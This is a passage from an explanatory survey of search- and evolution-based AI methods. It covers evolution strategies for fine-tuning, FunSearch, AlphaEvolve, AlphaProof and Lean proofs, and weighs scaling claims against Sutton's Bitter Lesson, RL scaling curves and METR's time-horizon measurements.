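Here d is the number of weights, T is the number of updates and N is the number of copies per update. In their experiment, α was 0.00075, d was about four billion and N was 30. The formula gives a length of about 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0. For GRPO, the lengths were 1.0 and 1.8.

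Nearly all the change in the ES model's weights was therefore noise, and it was nearly orthogonal to the change GRPO made. Yet averages of the two models' weights performed about as well as either model. This fits a loss landscape with a low effective rank, in which moving the weights in most random directions barely changes the loss.

Directions that are flat for one task may not be flat for another, so a model trained on one task risks forgetting others. After training on all four tasks in turn, the ES model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's had risen to 78.3%. The loss was not uniform, however, as ES gained 2.2 points on a test of following instructions, while GRPO lost 1.3.

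Fewer updates reduce the drift, and in Hoy and colleagues' experiments, 100 updates per task caused much less forgetting of earlier tasks than 300. More copies also reduce the drift, but by the formula, using ten times as many reduces it only about threefold. Using just 30 copies saves compute but makes the drift large.

### Getting one of many answers right

A model's average accuracy doesn't show how varied its answers are. Suppose one model always solves six of ten problems and never solves the other four, while another has a 50% chance on each problem. The first does better with one attempt per problem, but with 100 attempts the second will almost certainly solve all ten. This matters where a program can check the answers, as with computer-checked proofs.

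Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, measured the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, for models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On school math problems, ES typically caught up with reinforcement learning at two attempts and did better with more. With many attempts, some of the models trained by reinforcement learning did worse than they had before fine-tuning. ES models did better than the original models at every k tested, up to 128.

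The likely reason is that reinforcement learning makes a few successful kinds of answer more and more probable, until the model rarely tries other kinds. This is the best case so far for using ES on language models, though it comes from the laboratory that ran the original Countdown experiments. For the largest models, the team compared ES with public models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

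### How EGGROLL tests a million copies

Thirty copies may be enough for fine-tuning, but some tasks need many more. On a GPU, the bottleneck is moving the weights rather than multiplying them. GPUs are fast when they load a number from memory once and use it many times. If every copy has its own noise on every weight, the GPU uses each altered weight only once before loading or generating another.

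EGGROLL, the method in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, gives the noise a simpler structure. The weights of a typical layer form a table, W, which the network multiplies by the layer's input, x. A table with 4,096 rows and columns would normally need 16.8 million random numbers per copy. EGGROLL draws only two lists of 4,096 numbers, a and b, and adds σaᵢbⱼ to the weight in row i and column j. The layer's output is then

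Wx + σa(b · x)

All the copies share W, so the GPU can calculate Wx for thousands of them together. For each copy, it then multiplies b by x to get a single number and adds that multiple of σa to Wx. When the model has billions of parameters and the population is large, this makes training about 100 times faster than ordinary ES, and up to 91% as fast as running the model.

Each perturbation has rank one, so it can change the layer's output only along the single direction a. Because the update sums thousands of these perturbations, it can still change the weights in any pattern. Kaya and Hashemi calculated that for a table of this size, the low rank increases the sampling error by only 0.098% compared with ordinary noise.

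Low-rank noise can also change where the search goes. Researchers constructed an example in which EGGROLL moves away from the best solution, on average, because its perturbations are large enough to reach regions where the loss is far from quadratic. If the loss is quadratic everywhere, the average update is exactly right. This shows that EGGROLL can fail in principle, but the researchers did not show that real language models behave this way.

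A more practical problem was that EGGROLL tested every direction twice, forwards and backwards. Kaya and Hashemi tested each direction once and compared its score with the average of the others. Given equal training time, this did significantly better in 11 of 14 fine-tuning experiments and significantly worse in none. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it added about eight percentage points on each of two sets of math problems.

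In fine-tuning with the same hardware and time, EGGROLL raised a 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model to 35% on Countdown, compared with 23% for GRPO. But RWKV-7 is a recurrent network, which leaves more memory free for testing copies of the model than a transformer does. EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once on each GPU, while GRPO could generate only 64. On Qwen transformers, the two methods performed about equally well.

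### A language model trained from scratch

The same team also used EGGROLL to train a small language model from random weights. They designed a six-layer recurrent network that stores all its weights as 8-bit integers. Instead of ordinary activation functions, it relies on 8-bit numbers being cut off at their limits. Such a network has no usable slope for backpropagation, but ES can still train it because ES uses only the score.

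With 1,048,576 copies per update, the model trained with EGGROLL reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte on new text. A transformer with the same number and width of layers, trained by plain gradient descent, reached 3.58. Both used 16 sequences of text per update, but EGGROLL took about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

This is good evidence that ES can train a language model without gradients, and that more compute lets it learn more from the same text. Results improved greatly as the population grew from two copies to over a million.

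This result isn't evidence that ES is more efficient than backpropagation. The two networks had different architectures, which may explain part of the difference. Plain gradient descent is also a weak baseline for transformers, which engineers usually train with methods that adapt the step size for each weight. A compute-matched test would have to give the transformer 180 times as many GPU-hours, for example by making it larger or training it on the text repeatedly.

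The factor of 180 probably understates the difference in computation, because each EGGROLL update tested over a million copies, while the transformer processed 16 sequences forwards and backwards. A batch that small would leave much of a modern GPU idle.

Both models were also very weak. Guessing every byte at random gives a loss of 8 bits per byte, while Hoffmann's formula predicts a loss of about 0.7 bits per byte for Chinchilla, if a token averages four bytes. The figures come from different texts, but the gap is large enough that this experiment can't show how ES would perform at the scale of a useful language model.

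### How much depends on earlier training by gradients

A population of two did far worse than larger ones when training from scratch, while a population of 30 was enough to fine-tune models thousands of times larger. Qiu and colleagues suggest that only a few directions matter in a pretrained model. Hoy and colleagues cite later research finding this pattern in the curvature of fine-tuning landscapes. Pretraining by gradient descent may therefore have made the problem much easier for ES.

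Pretraining also gives the model answers worth selecting. A model with random weights would produce gibberish on Countdown, and all 30 copies would almost certainly fail, so ES would have no signal to learn from. The smallest Qwen model solved only 0.1% of the puzzles before fine-tuning, but it had already learned to write numbers and arithmetic. Results with many attempts also show that models can often solve a problem occasionally before fine-tuning, so much of the improvement consists of making existing abilities more reliable.

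Reinforcement learning depends on pretraining for the same reasons, so this isn't a disadvantage of ES compared with GRPO. But it limits what the fine-tuning results can show about evolution as a way to produce intelligence. In one of EGGROLL's largest experiments, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 13% to 30% on a difficult math competition after 12 hours on 32 GPUs. At roughly 10¹⁵ FLOPS per GPU, that is at most 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than half a percent of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Gradient descent had already produced most of the model's ability. ES was useful at this stage because GRPO would have needed more memory than the GPUs had.

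## 2023–2026: evolutionary and symbolic search guided by neural networks

A language model can also write the candidates from which an evolutionary algorithm selects, without any change to the model's weights. In a symbolic system, a neural network can suggest which rule to apply next. Both methods keep the old search loop but replace its random or hand-written part with a trained model.

### How FunSearch evolves programs

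FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, evolves programs as Koza's genetic programming did, but a language model modifies them. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied it to the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). In the eight-dimensional version, each point has eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, which gives 6,561 points. The task is to choose as many points as possible with no three on a line, where a line that leaves one side of the grid re-enters on the opposite side.

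The researchers wrote most of the program themselves. It gives every point a priority, goes through the points from the highest priority to the lowest, and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch evolves only the function that calculates the priorities:

1. Choose one of several separate populations, called islands, and draw two programs from it, with better odds for high scores and short code.
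2. Show both programs to the language model, the worse one first, and have it write the next version.
3. Run the new program. Discard it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer. Otherwise, store it on the same island with its score, which is the number of points it managed to choose. Go back to step 1.

Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. This limits premature convergence because one program can't immediately spread to every island.

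FunSearch found a set of 512 points, compared with a previous record of 496. Only four of 140 runs managed this.

### What the language model adds

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* tests each part of FunSearch on a related problem, in which a complete solution has 3,003 vectors. The full system found a complete solution in two of five runs. A version that showed the model one program at a time succeeded once. Versions with a single island or without the hand-written skeleton never succeeded, and neither did a version without evolution, which gave the model the same initial program every time.

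The team also kept the loop but replaced the language model with random mutations, which inserted, deleted or changed single operations. They tried to tune these mutations so that the random version could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, but kept finding missing operations that they had to add by hand. The random version did better than they expected, but every run stopped improving at least 240 vectors short of a complete solution, even after more than 50 million programs, while about two million were enough with the language model.

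The comparison did not give both versions equal compute. A random edit takes almost no computation, while a 15-billion-parameter model, like one the team tried, uses about 30 billion FLOP per generated token. But the random version had plateaued, so more compute would probably not have closed the gap. Random edits to single operations have the same weakness that Minsky saw in Friedberg's machine. A model trained on a large amount of code can make coherent changes to several lines at once.

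FunSearch also completed larger cases than a symbolic solver. The team split each problem of this type into 1,024 parts and ran a modern SAT solver on every part for at least 50 hours. Without extra hand-written constraints, the solver completed only the smallest test case, with nine coordinates, while FunSearch completed cases with up to 12. The solver has to assign values to a very large number of variables, but a short program can describe an enormous set if it has a regular structure. For example, a few lines of evolved code produced a set of 237,984 vectors.

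People then helped the search further by noticing a symmetry in one of the evolved programs and restricting later searches to symmetric solutions. This made the 15-coordinate case tractable.

### AlphaEvolve edits whole files

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a successor that can change hundreds of lines of code instead of one short function. The system draws a parent program and several others from its database and puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background information from the user. A language model replies with a list of passages to replace. The system makes the replacements, runs the new program and stores it with its scores. Tests can become harder in stages, so that weak programs fail before using much compute. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the language model as the source of mutations and the user's test as the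 fitness function.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or tables of numbers. The method takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The ordinary method takes 64, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that looks for such methods by gradient descent and evolved it through 15 mutations. The evolved program then found the new method, still by gradient descent.

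Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve and compared the results at the same compute budget. Results on the matrix problem were clearly worse when the model always received the initial program, when the prompt contained no background information, and when the system used only a small model. FunSearch needed millions of samples and gained nothing from larger models. AlphaEvolve needs thousands and improves with better models, so it can benefit from progress in training language models as well as from a longer search.

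### How much does the evolution add?

These tests left open whether a much simpler loop would have done as well. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared two simple methods with more elaborate ones. Independent sampling asks the model for many programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores, and asks for more. The table counts the tasks on which each did at least as well as an evolutionary system:

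| Tasks | Limit for each method | Evolutionary system | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 | 6 |
| 10 optimization problems | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 8 | 8 |
| 10 machine learning competitions | 24 hours per competition | AIDE | 2 | 6 |

How people set up a problem affected the results more than the choice of search method. For one of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and all three methods then reached 0.3482. Expert hints in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found its best circle packing in all three runs with hints and in one of three without them.

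The comparison is limited because the team ran ShinkaEvolve only once per mathematical problem and because $20 was too little for the hardest one. That problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. None of the three methods got beyond 438 spheres, while AlphaEvolve had reached 593, probably with a much larger budget. However, Gideoni and colleagues cite later work by George Tsoukalas and others, in which a very simple system rivaled AlphaEvolve at finding proofs on budgets of hundreds of dollars.

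*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports results that favor evolution. With an open model of 30 billion parameters, its full evolutionary method was the only version that beat AlphaEvolve at packing 32 circles into a square. On the 26-circle problem, a simpler evolutionary loop needed more than twice as many tests to match the full method's result. Gideoni and colleagues may have reached a different conclusion partly because they used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model that may benefit less from selection.

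*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) analyzed 121 runs of four such systems. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, but changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. The team then used a standard optimizer to tune the settings of programs from the middle of the mathematical runs, with only 24 tests each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program did at least as well as the best program from the whole run.

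Reusing earlier programs therefore seems to help on many problems, but the evidence that elaborate selection methods help is weak. Much of the late progress in these runs came from parameter tuning, which older optimizers do with less compute.

### Program search on the ARC puzzles

Program search also helps solve the ARC-AGI puzzles, which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The winner of a 2020 competition tried combinations of hand-written grid operations by brute force and solved about 21% of the hidden puzzles. Such a search runs into the combinatorial explosion as the programs get longer.

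In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had the language model GPT-4o write thousands of programs for each ARC puzzle and kept those that reproduced the puzzle's examples. This solved about 50% of a public set of puzzles. The two scores come from different puzzles and very different amounts of compute, so the gap between them only roughly measures what the model contributed. Greenblatt's method needed no elaborate evolutionary search, and Gideoni and colleagues note that many of the best ARC methods also generate many programs and choose the best.

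### How Lean checks a proof

FunSearch's developers excluded theorem proving because they saw no way to score a partial proof. But a computer can check a complete proof exactly. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a person or program states the theorem in a formal language and builds the proof with commands called tactics. For example, one tactic splits the goal "A and B" into two goals, A and B. The tactics produce a data structure that contains every logical step from the axioms to the conclusion. A part of Lean called the kernel then checks that each step follows the rules, so it rejects a language model's proof if any step is wrong, even if the argument seems plausible.

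This test doesn't measure how close a failed attempt came, so a prover needs another source of guidance. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, learns that guidance. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its network of three billion parameters, which takes the current goals as input, proposes tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will take. A tree search tries the tactics in Lean and concentrates on the most promising branches.

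The network first learned from 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then from about 300,000 steps in proofs written by people. After that, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove statements from a collection of about 80 million, which a language model had produced by translating roughly a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Each proof or disproof that Lean accepted became new training material.

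The trained system solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 search steps per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search. After training, increasing the search time from two minutes to 12 hours on one of Google's AI chips, a 360-fold increase, raised the share of Olympiad problems solved by just over 10 percentage points, or about four points for each tenfold increase. Further training on variations of each problem added another 15 points but took far more compute.

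At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached a silver medalist's score, though it needed days of computation. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two newer systems each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for university students. In January 2026, a system called Aristotle produced a Lean proof for an open problem posed by Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls the problem the first recognized Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously.

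### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with its model Claude. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no conventional paper. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. A 76,000-line version followed five days later and also passed Rubinstein's checks.

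The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the day after its release. Experts had already added the statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the whole proof.

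In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's description of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis in an earlier attempt but had found a lesser result. Claude wrote up that result, Alpöge and a colleague examined it, and another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version.

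The proof shows the value of an exact test, because mathematicians could be sure it was correct before they understood it. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, still depended on 13 statements that it did not prove in ordinary mathematical terms. However, a finished proof is poor evidence of how much searching it took or of who had which idea.

### Why informed guesses change the arithmetic

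Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and only one of 100 options is right at each step. Random choices succeed once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. If a network picks the right option half the time, one attempt in about a million succeeds. If it is right 90% of the time, one in eight does.

The number of attempts still grows exponentially with the length of the proof, but much more slowly. If p is the chance of choosing each step correctly, C attempts are enough for a proof of about

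log C / log (1/p)

steps. A million times more compute therefore adds three steps when p is 1%, 20 steps when it is 50%, and 131 steps when it is 90%. Training raises p, so each later increase in search reaches further. Real proofs can take many routes, and a tree search can abandon a bad start, so the figures are only illustrative. They fit AlphaProof's results, though, in which training achieved what extra search alone could not.

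The same reasoning applies to evolving programs, where p is the chance that a change is useful. Random mutation made p tiny. Koza's group raised it by choosing suitable components for each field, and a language model raises it across many fields because it has learned from programs people wrote.

### Vindication or dependence?

On one reading of these results, the older researchers had the right method and lacked only a good source of candidates. FunSearch's islands come directly from genetic algorithms, and both FunSearch and AlphaEvolve did worse without evolution. Lean is a symbolic system in the strict sense, and AlphaProof is the kind of neural and symbolic hybrid that Gary Marcus had long called for.

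The other reading is that the old methods still don't scale by themselves. FunSearch's loop plateaued with random mutations, and independent sampling from a strong model often did as well as evolution. The model's knowledge can also limit the search. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), evolution raised the score of a program for predicting molecular properties from 0.791 to only 0.797 when it relied on what the model already knew, but to 0.815 with access to published research.

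The evidence supports the second reading for the search. Replacing the language model with random edits caused a lasting drop in performance, while replacing evolution with simple sampling often made little difference. The case that the exact test was vindicated is stronger, because without it nobody could have selected the good programs from millions of candidates or trusted 17 million lines of proof within a day.

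Under either reading, people still have to define success. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Its users mainly have to supply a good test rather than enter knowledge one statement at a time, as Lenat's experts did for Cyc, but writing that test is still slow work.

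## 2019–2026: judging present scaling claims by this record

AlphaEvolve's users supply a test of success and leave most of the rest to computation. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, thinks AI researchers should have worked more like this all along. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he concluded from 70 years of research that general methods that use computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin".

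### What the Bitter Lesson claims

Sutton's explanation starts with the falling price of computing. Over a single research project, the available compute hardly changes, so adding human knowledge looks like the best way to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, far more compute arrives. He describes the same history in field after field:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program.
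2. The program gets better, which is satisfying.
3. Progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way.
4. A breakthrough comes from an opposing approach, which scales up search and learning.

His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. A program using deep search beat Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Search succeeded in Go 20 years later, helped by programs that learned to judge positions through self-play. In speech, statistical models replaced hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features such as edges.

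Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. He thinks researchers should build into AI systems only methods for discovering things, not what people have already discovered.

### General methods that did not win

Genetic algorithms fit this recommendation very well. They are a form of search, need little knowledge of the subject, and are easy to split across thousands of processors. But they did worse than gradient descent at training networks, and worse than simple hill climbing on a problem designed to suit genetic algorithms. Resolution theorem provers were also general, but combinatorial explosion stopped them after a few steps.

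One way to reconcile this with the essay is to read it as claiming only that whatever wins in the long run will be a general method, even though many general methods will lose. That claim fits the record, but it would not have helped anyone in 1998 choose between a genetic algorithm and backpropagation. Another way is to say that genetic algorithms did not "leverage" computation, because they turned so little of it into performance. The claim is then close to a tautology, since the methods that gain most from compute will do best when there is more of it. On either reading, finding out which methods gain most from compute requires measurement.

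Sutton's essay is much more convincing about its main target, hand-built knowledge. Cyc's staff entered facts no faster in 2017 than in 1984, despite having faster computers. Chess is a less clear example than Sutton suggests. Deep Blue relied partly on an evaluation function designed by people, and later programs improved at least as much through better methods as through faster computers. Sutton could fairly answer that Stockfish's developers used compute to find many of their improvements, by running huge numbers of test games.

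### Survivorship, human design and the hardware lottery

Sutton chose his four examples knowing how they had turned out. A fairer sample would include Tierra, CAM-Brain and the other projects that relied on computation and gained little from it. This objection counts against any claim that general methods usually succeed. It is weaker against the claim that they eventually beat hand-written knowledge, because that claim has since held for language models, which Sutton could not have selected in hindsight. He wrote the essay a year before GPT-3, and language models went on to outperform hand-built language systems at almost everything.

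The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in an essay, *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people had designed the networks that recognize images. The convolutional layers in these networks apply the same small filter everywhere in a picture, so the network doesn't have to learn separately to recognize a cat on the left and a cat on the right. In Brooks's view, researchers were now using their ingenuity to design networks instead of features.

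Later work partly answers him. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained transformers on images with much less of this built-in structure. The transformers did slightly worse than convolutional networks when trained on 1.3 million images, but better when trained on 300 million. More data made up for the missing design, as Sutton would expect. But people also designed the transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it improved faster with compute than the LSTM did. Human design can therefore determine how much a method gains from compute.

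Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, raised a different problem in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). A research idea can win because it suits the chips and software of its time, even if other ideas are just as good. Neural networks themselves were at a disadvantage for decades because they didn't suit the available hardware. In Hooker's example, a network learned to recognize cats in 2012 using 16,000 ordinary processor cores. A year later, another team did the same job with two cores and four graphics processors.

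The hardware lottery has affected evolution strategies too. EGGROLL sped them up mainly by arranging the random noise to suit graphics processors, so part of their earlier disadvantage came from a poor match between method and chip. But their 3,300-fold disadvantage in computation on handwritten digits doesn't depend on the chip. Hardware is an even poorer explanation for Cyc's failure to scale. It is hardest to rule out as an explanation for methods that nobody has tried on suitable chips, because their performance on those chips hasn't been measured.

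### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton does not see language models as the best confirmation of the Bitter Lesson, though many people do. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that these models learn to imitate what people write, whereas an animal learns from what happens when it acts. In his view, a model that predicts text has no goal in the world, so it gets no feedback on whether its answer was right. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, which would make language models another case of researchers relying too much on human knowledge.

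Patel replied that imitation and experience can work together, because a model that has learned from text is a good starting point for learning by trial and error. AlphaProof learned this way, first from human text and proofs and then from its own attempts. Its success supports Sutton's emphasis on experience but counts against treating language models as a dead end. Sutton's worry about human text is still reasonable, because the supply is limited.

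### Questions for a scaling claim

The earlier failures suggest what to ask when someone says that a method will keep improving with compute:

- Has anyone measured a curve, and over how many orders of magnitude? Koza's inventions became more impressive as his computers got faster, but his problems and methods changed along the way.
- Did the rival methods get the same compute? EGGROLL beat a transformer only after using about 180 times as many GPU-hours.
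- How fast does the cost rise as the problems get larger? For resolution provers, it exploded within a few rounds.
- What else does the method need, and could it run out? Cyc needed people to write assertions.
- Does the measured score track the ability people care about? One of Fogel's evolved machines predicted primes with 81% accuracy by always answering "not prime".

### Pretraining laws

The scaling laws for training on text are strongest in the range they cover. Some of Kaplan and colleagues' trends span more than seven orders of magnitude, and GPT-3 later stayed close to the trend with about 100 times more compute than the models used to fit it. By comparison, hippke's curve for a single chess program spans less than four orders of magnitude. The comparison with LSTMs also took compute into account, though nobody has tested most other rivals with a similar amount of compute.

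In Hoffmann's formula, the part of the loss that a better model could remove falls roughly as compute to the power −0.15, so halving it takes about 90 times as much compute. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, each halving will take nearly three years.

Text is the input most likely to run out. Hoffmann's correction implies that data should grow roughly as the square root of compute. Chinchilla used 1.4 trillion tokens and about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, spent entirely on pretraining, would need about 100 trillion tokens. In 2024 Epoch AI put the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, three times that amount, which is enough for only nine times more compute. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating text up to four times in training works almost as well as using new text, which would raise the compute limit by another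 factor of 16. Developers can also generate text or use images and video, but Hoffmann's formula doesn't predict how well those will work.

The loss is also only an indirect measure of ability. Suppose an answer is 30 tokens long and every token has to be right. If the model gets each token right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it answers correctly 4% of the time. At 99% per token, it answers correctly 74% of the time. A smooth improvement in prediction can therefore look like a sudden new ability, and the scaling law does not predict when that will happen.

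### Reinforcement learning has a different curve

Developers have put a growing share of compute into reinforcement learning after pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the amount grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model, used only 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. From that level, reinforcement learning compute can grow about 27-fold before it equals pretraining compute. After that, it can't grow much faster than the whole compute budget.

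Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out what this compute buys. In most of their experiments, they trained a model with eight billion parameters on about 53,000 math problems and kept 1,000 of these for testing. They measured the pass rate, R, which is the share of the model's answers to the test problems that are correct, and fitted this curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

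- R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches.
- C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C_mid is the amount that brings half of the possible gain.
- B determines how steeply the curve rises.

For the longest run, B was 1.70, which means that twice C_mid yields 76% of the possible gain and four times yields 91%. Ten times yields 98%, so another tenfold increase would add only about 2% more.

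The team fitted the curve to the part of that run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, which gave a ceiling of 64.5%. They then continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the pass rate closely followed the prediction. A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, did badly on the same data, predicting that the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out the data before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's predicted ceiling to 74% but didn't change the first curve's prediction.

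This is a good forecast, but it extrapolates only a short way. The fitted data cover about one and a half orders of magnitude, and the test only doubled the compute.

The ceiling also applies to a particular recipe and model, not to reinforcement learning in general. When the team used more precise numbers in the model's last layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model surpassed the small one's performance with a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. Some training recipes that looked better on a small budget did worse on a large one, as Banko and Brill had found for language-learning algorithms in 2001. More compute for one recipe soon stops helping, so continued progress depends on better recipes and larger models.

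This training also depends on suitable problems. The model learns by comparing its 16 answers to the same question, so it learns nothing if all are right or all are wrong. As a model improves, it therefore learns less from a fixed set of problems. Problems with answers that a computer can check are plentiful in math and programming, but much scarcer in most other work.

The pass rate can also be misleading. When Khatri and colleagues used fewer problems per update, scores on separate tests stopped improving early while the pass rate on the original kind of problem kept rising.

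### METR's time horizons

The best-known chart of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Pay experts to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and record their times.
2. Have the AI model attempt each task several times.
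3. Fit a curve for the model's chance of success against the human time.
4. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. That is the model's 50% time horizon.

The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase per year. If that rate continued, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours about 22 months later.

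METR's chart plots time horizons against release dates rather than compute, so it isn't a scaling curve. Like a historical list of chess ratings, it combines the effects of bigger budgets, better methods and better data. The trend could slow if spending slowed, even if models still gained as much from compute as before.

The time horizon does address the difficulty of larger problems more directly than most measures, because it tracks task length. If a model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, doubling its horizon would require halving that chance. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would then have an 80% horizon of about nine hours and a 99% horizon of 23 minutes. Real models don't fit this assumption well. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results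 on the rest. Much of the failure rate therefore comes from particular tasks that the model can't do, rather than from random mistakes.

The trend is better established than the time horizons themselves. The post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

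METR's test is weakest on long tasks. In the January 2026 version, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks, which is one reason it needed new ones. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to the fitting procedure that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less.

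Equal multiples on the chart may not be equally hard to achieve either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. The early tenfold rise from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the later one from 30 minutes to five hours.

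METR gives reasons not to read a horizon as the length of job an AI can take over. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear tests of success, and its human testers are closer to new contractors than to experienced employees. The 22-month extrapolation is speculation about horizons of months or years, which METR (2026) called "fraught" in a January note because reasonable choices of tasks could lead to quite different trends.

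Models have done poorly on some tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November tests asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR says they are nevertheless improving on such tasks.

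Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) makes a stronger criticism, based on data from inside OpenAI and Google. The central estimates imply that AI achieved 80% success on real research tasks only when they were up to about 12 minutes long at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam compares these horizons with one of 26.7 hours at the same success rate, calculated from a general index of benchmark scores. For the same models, the horizons calculated from the index were 33 and 41 times those from the internal data.

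Part of this gap probably comes from the calculation. In METR's own November tests, the best public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, and their 80% horizons must be shorter. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. If a quarter of a company's requests can't be completed as written, even a perfect worker has an 80% horizon of zero. Naam discusses this objection too. Still, these explanations would have to account for a very large gap, which is in the direction one would expect from METR's caveats. The doubling time is good evidence of fast progress on well-defined software tasks, but poor evidence of how soon AI could do a year of a researcher's work.

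### Forecasts that were too low

A skeptic who had relied on all these cautions in 2025 would still have made worse predictions than an enthusiast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

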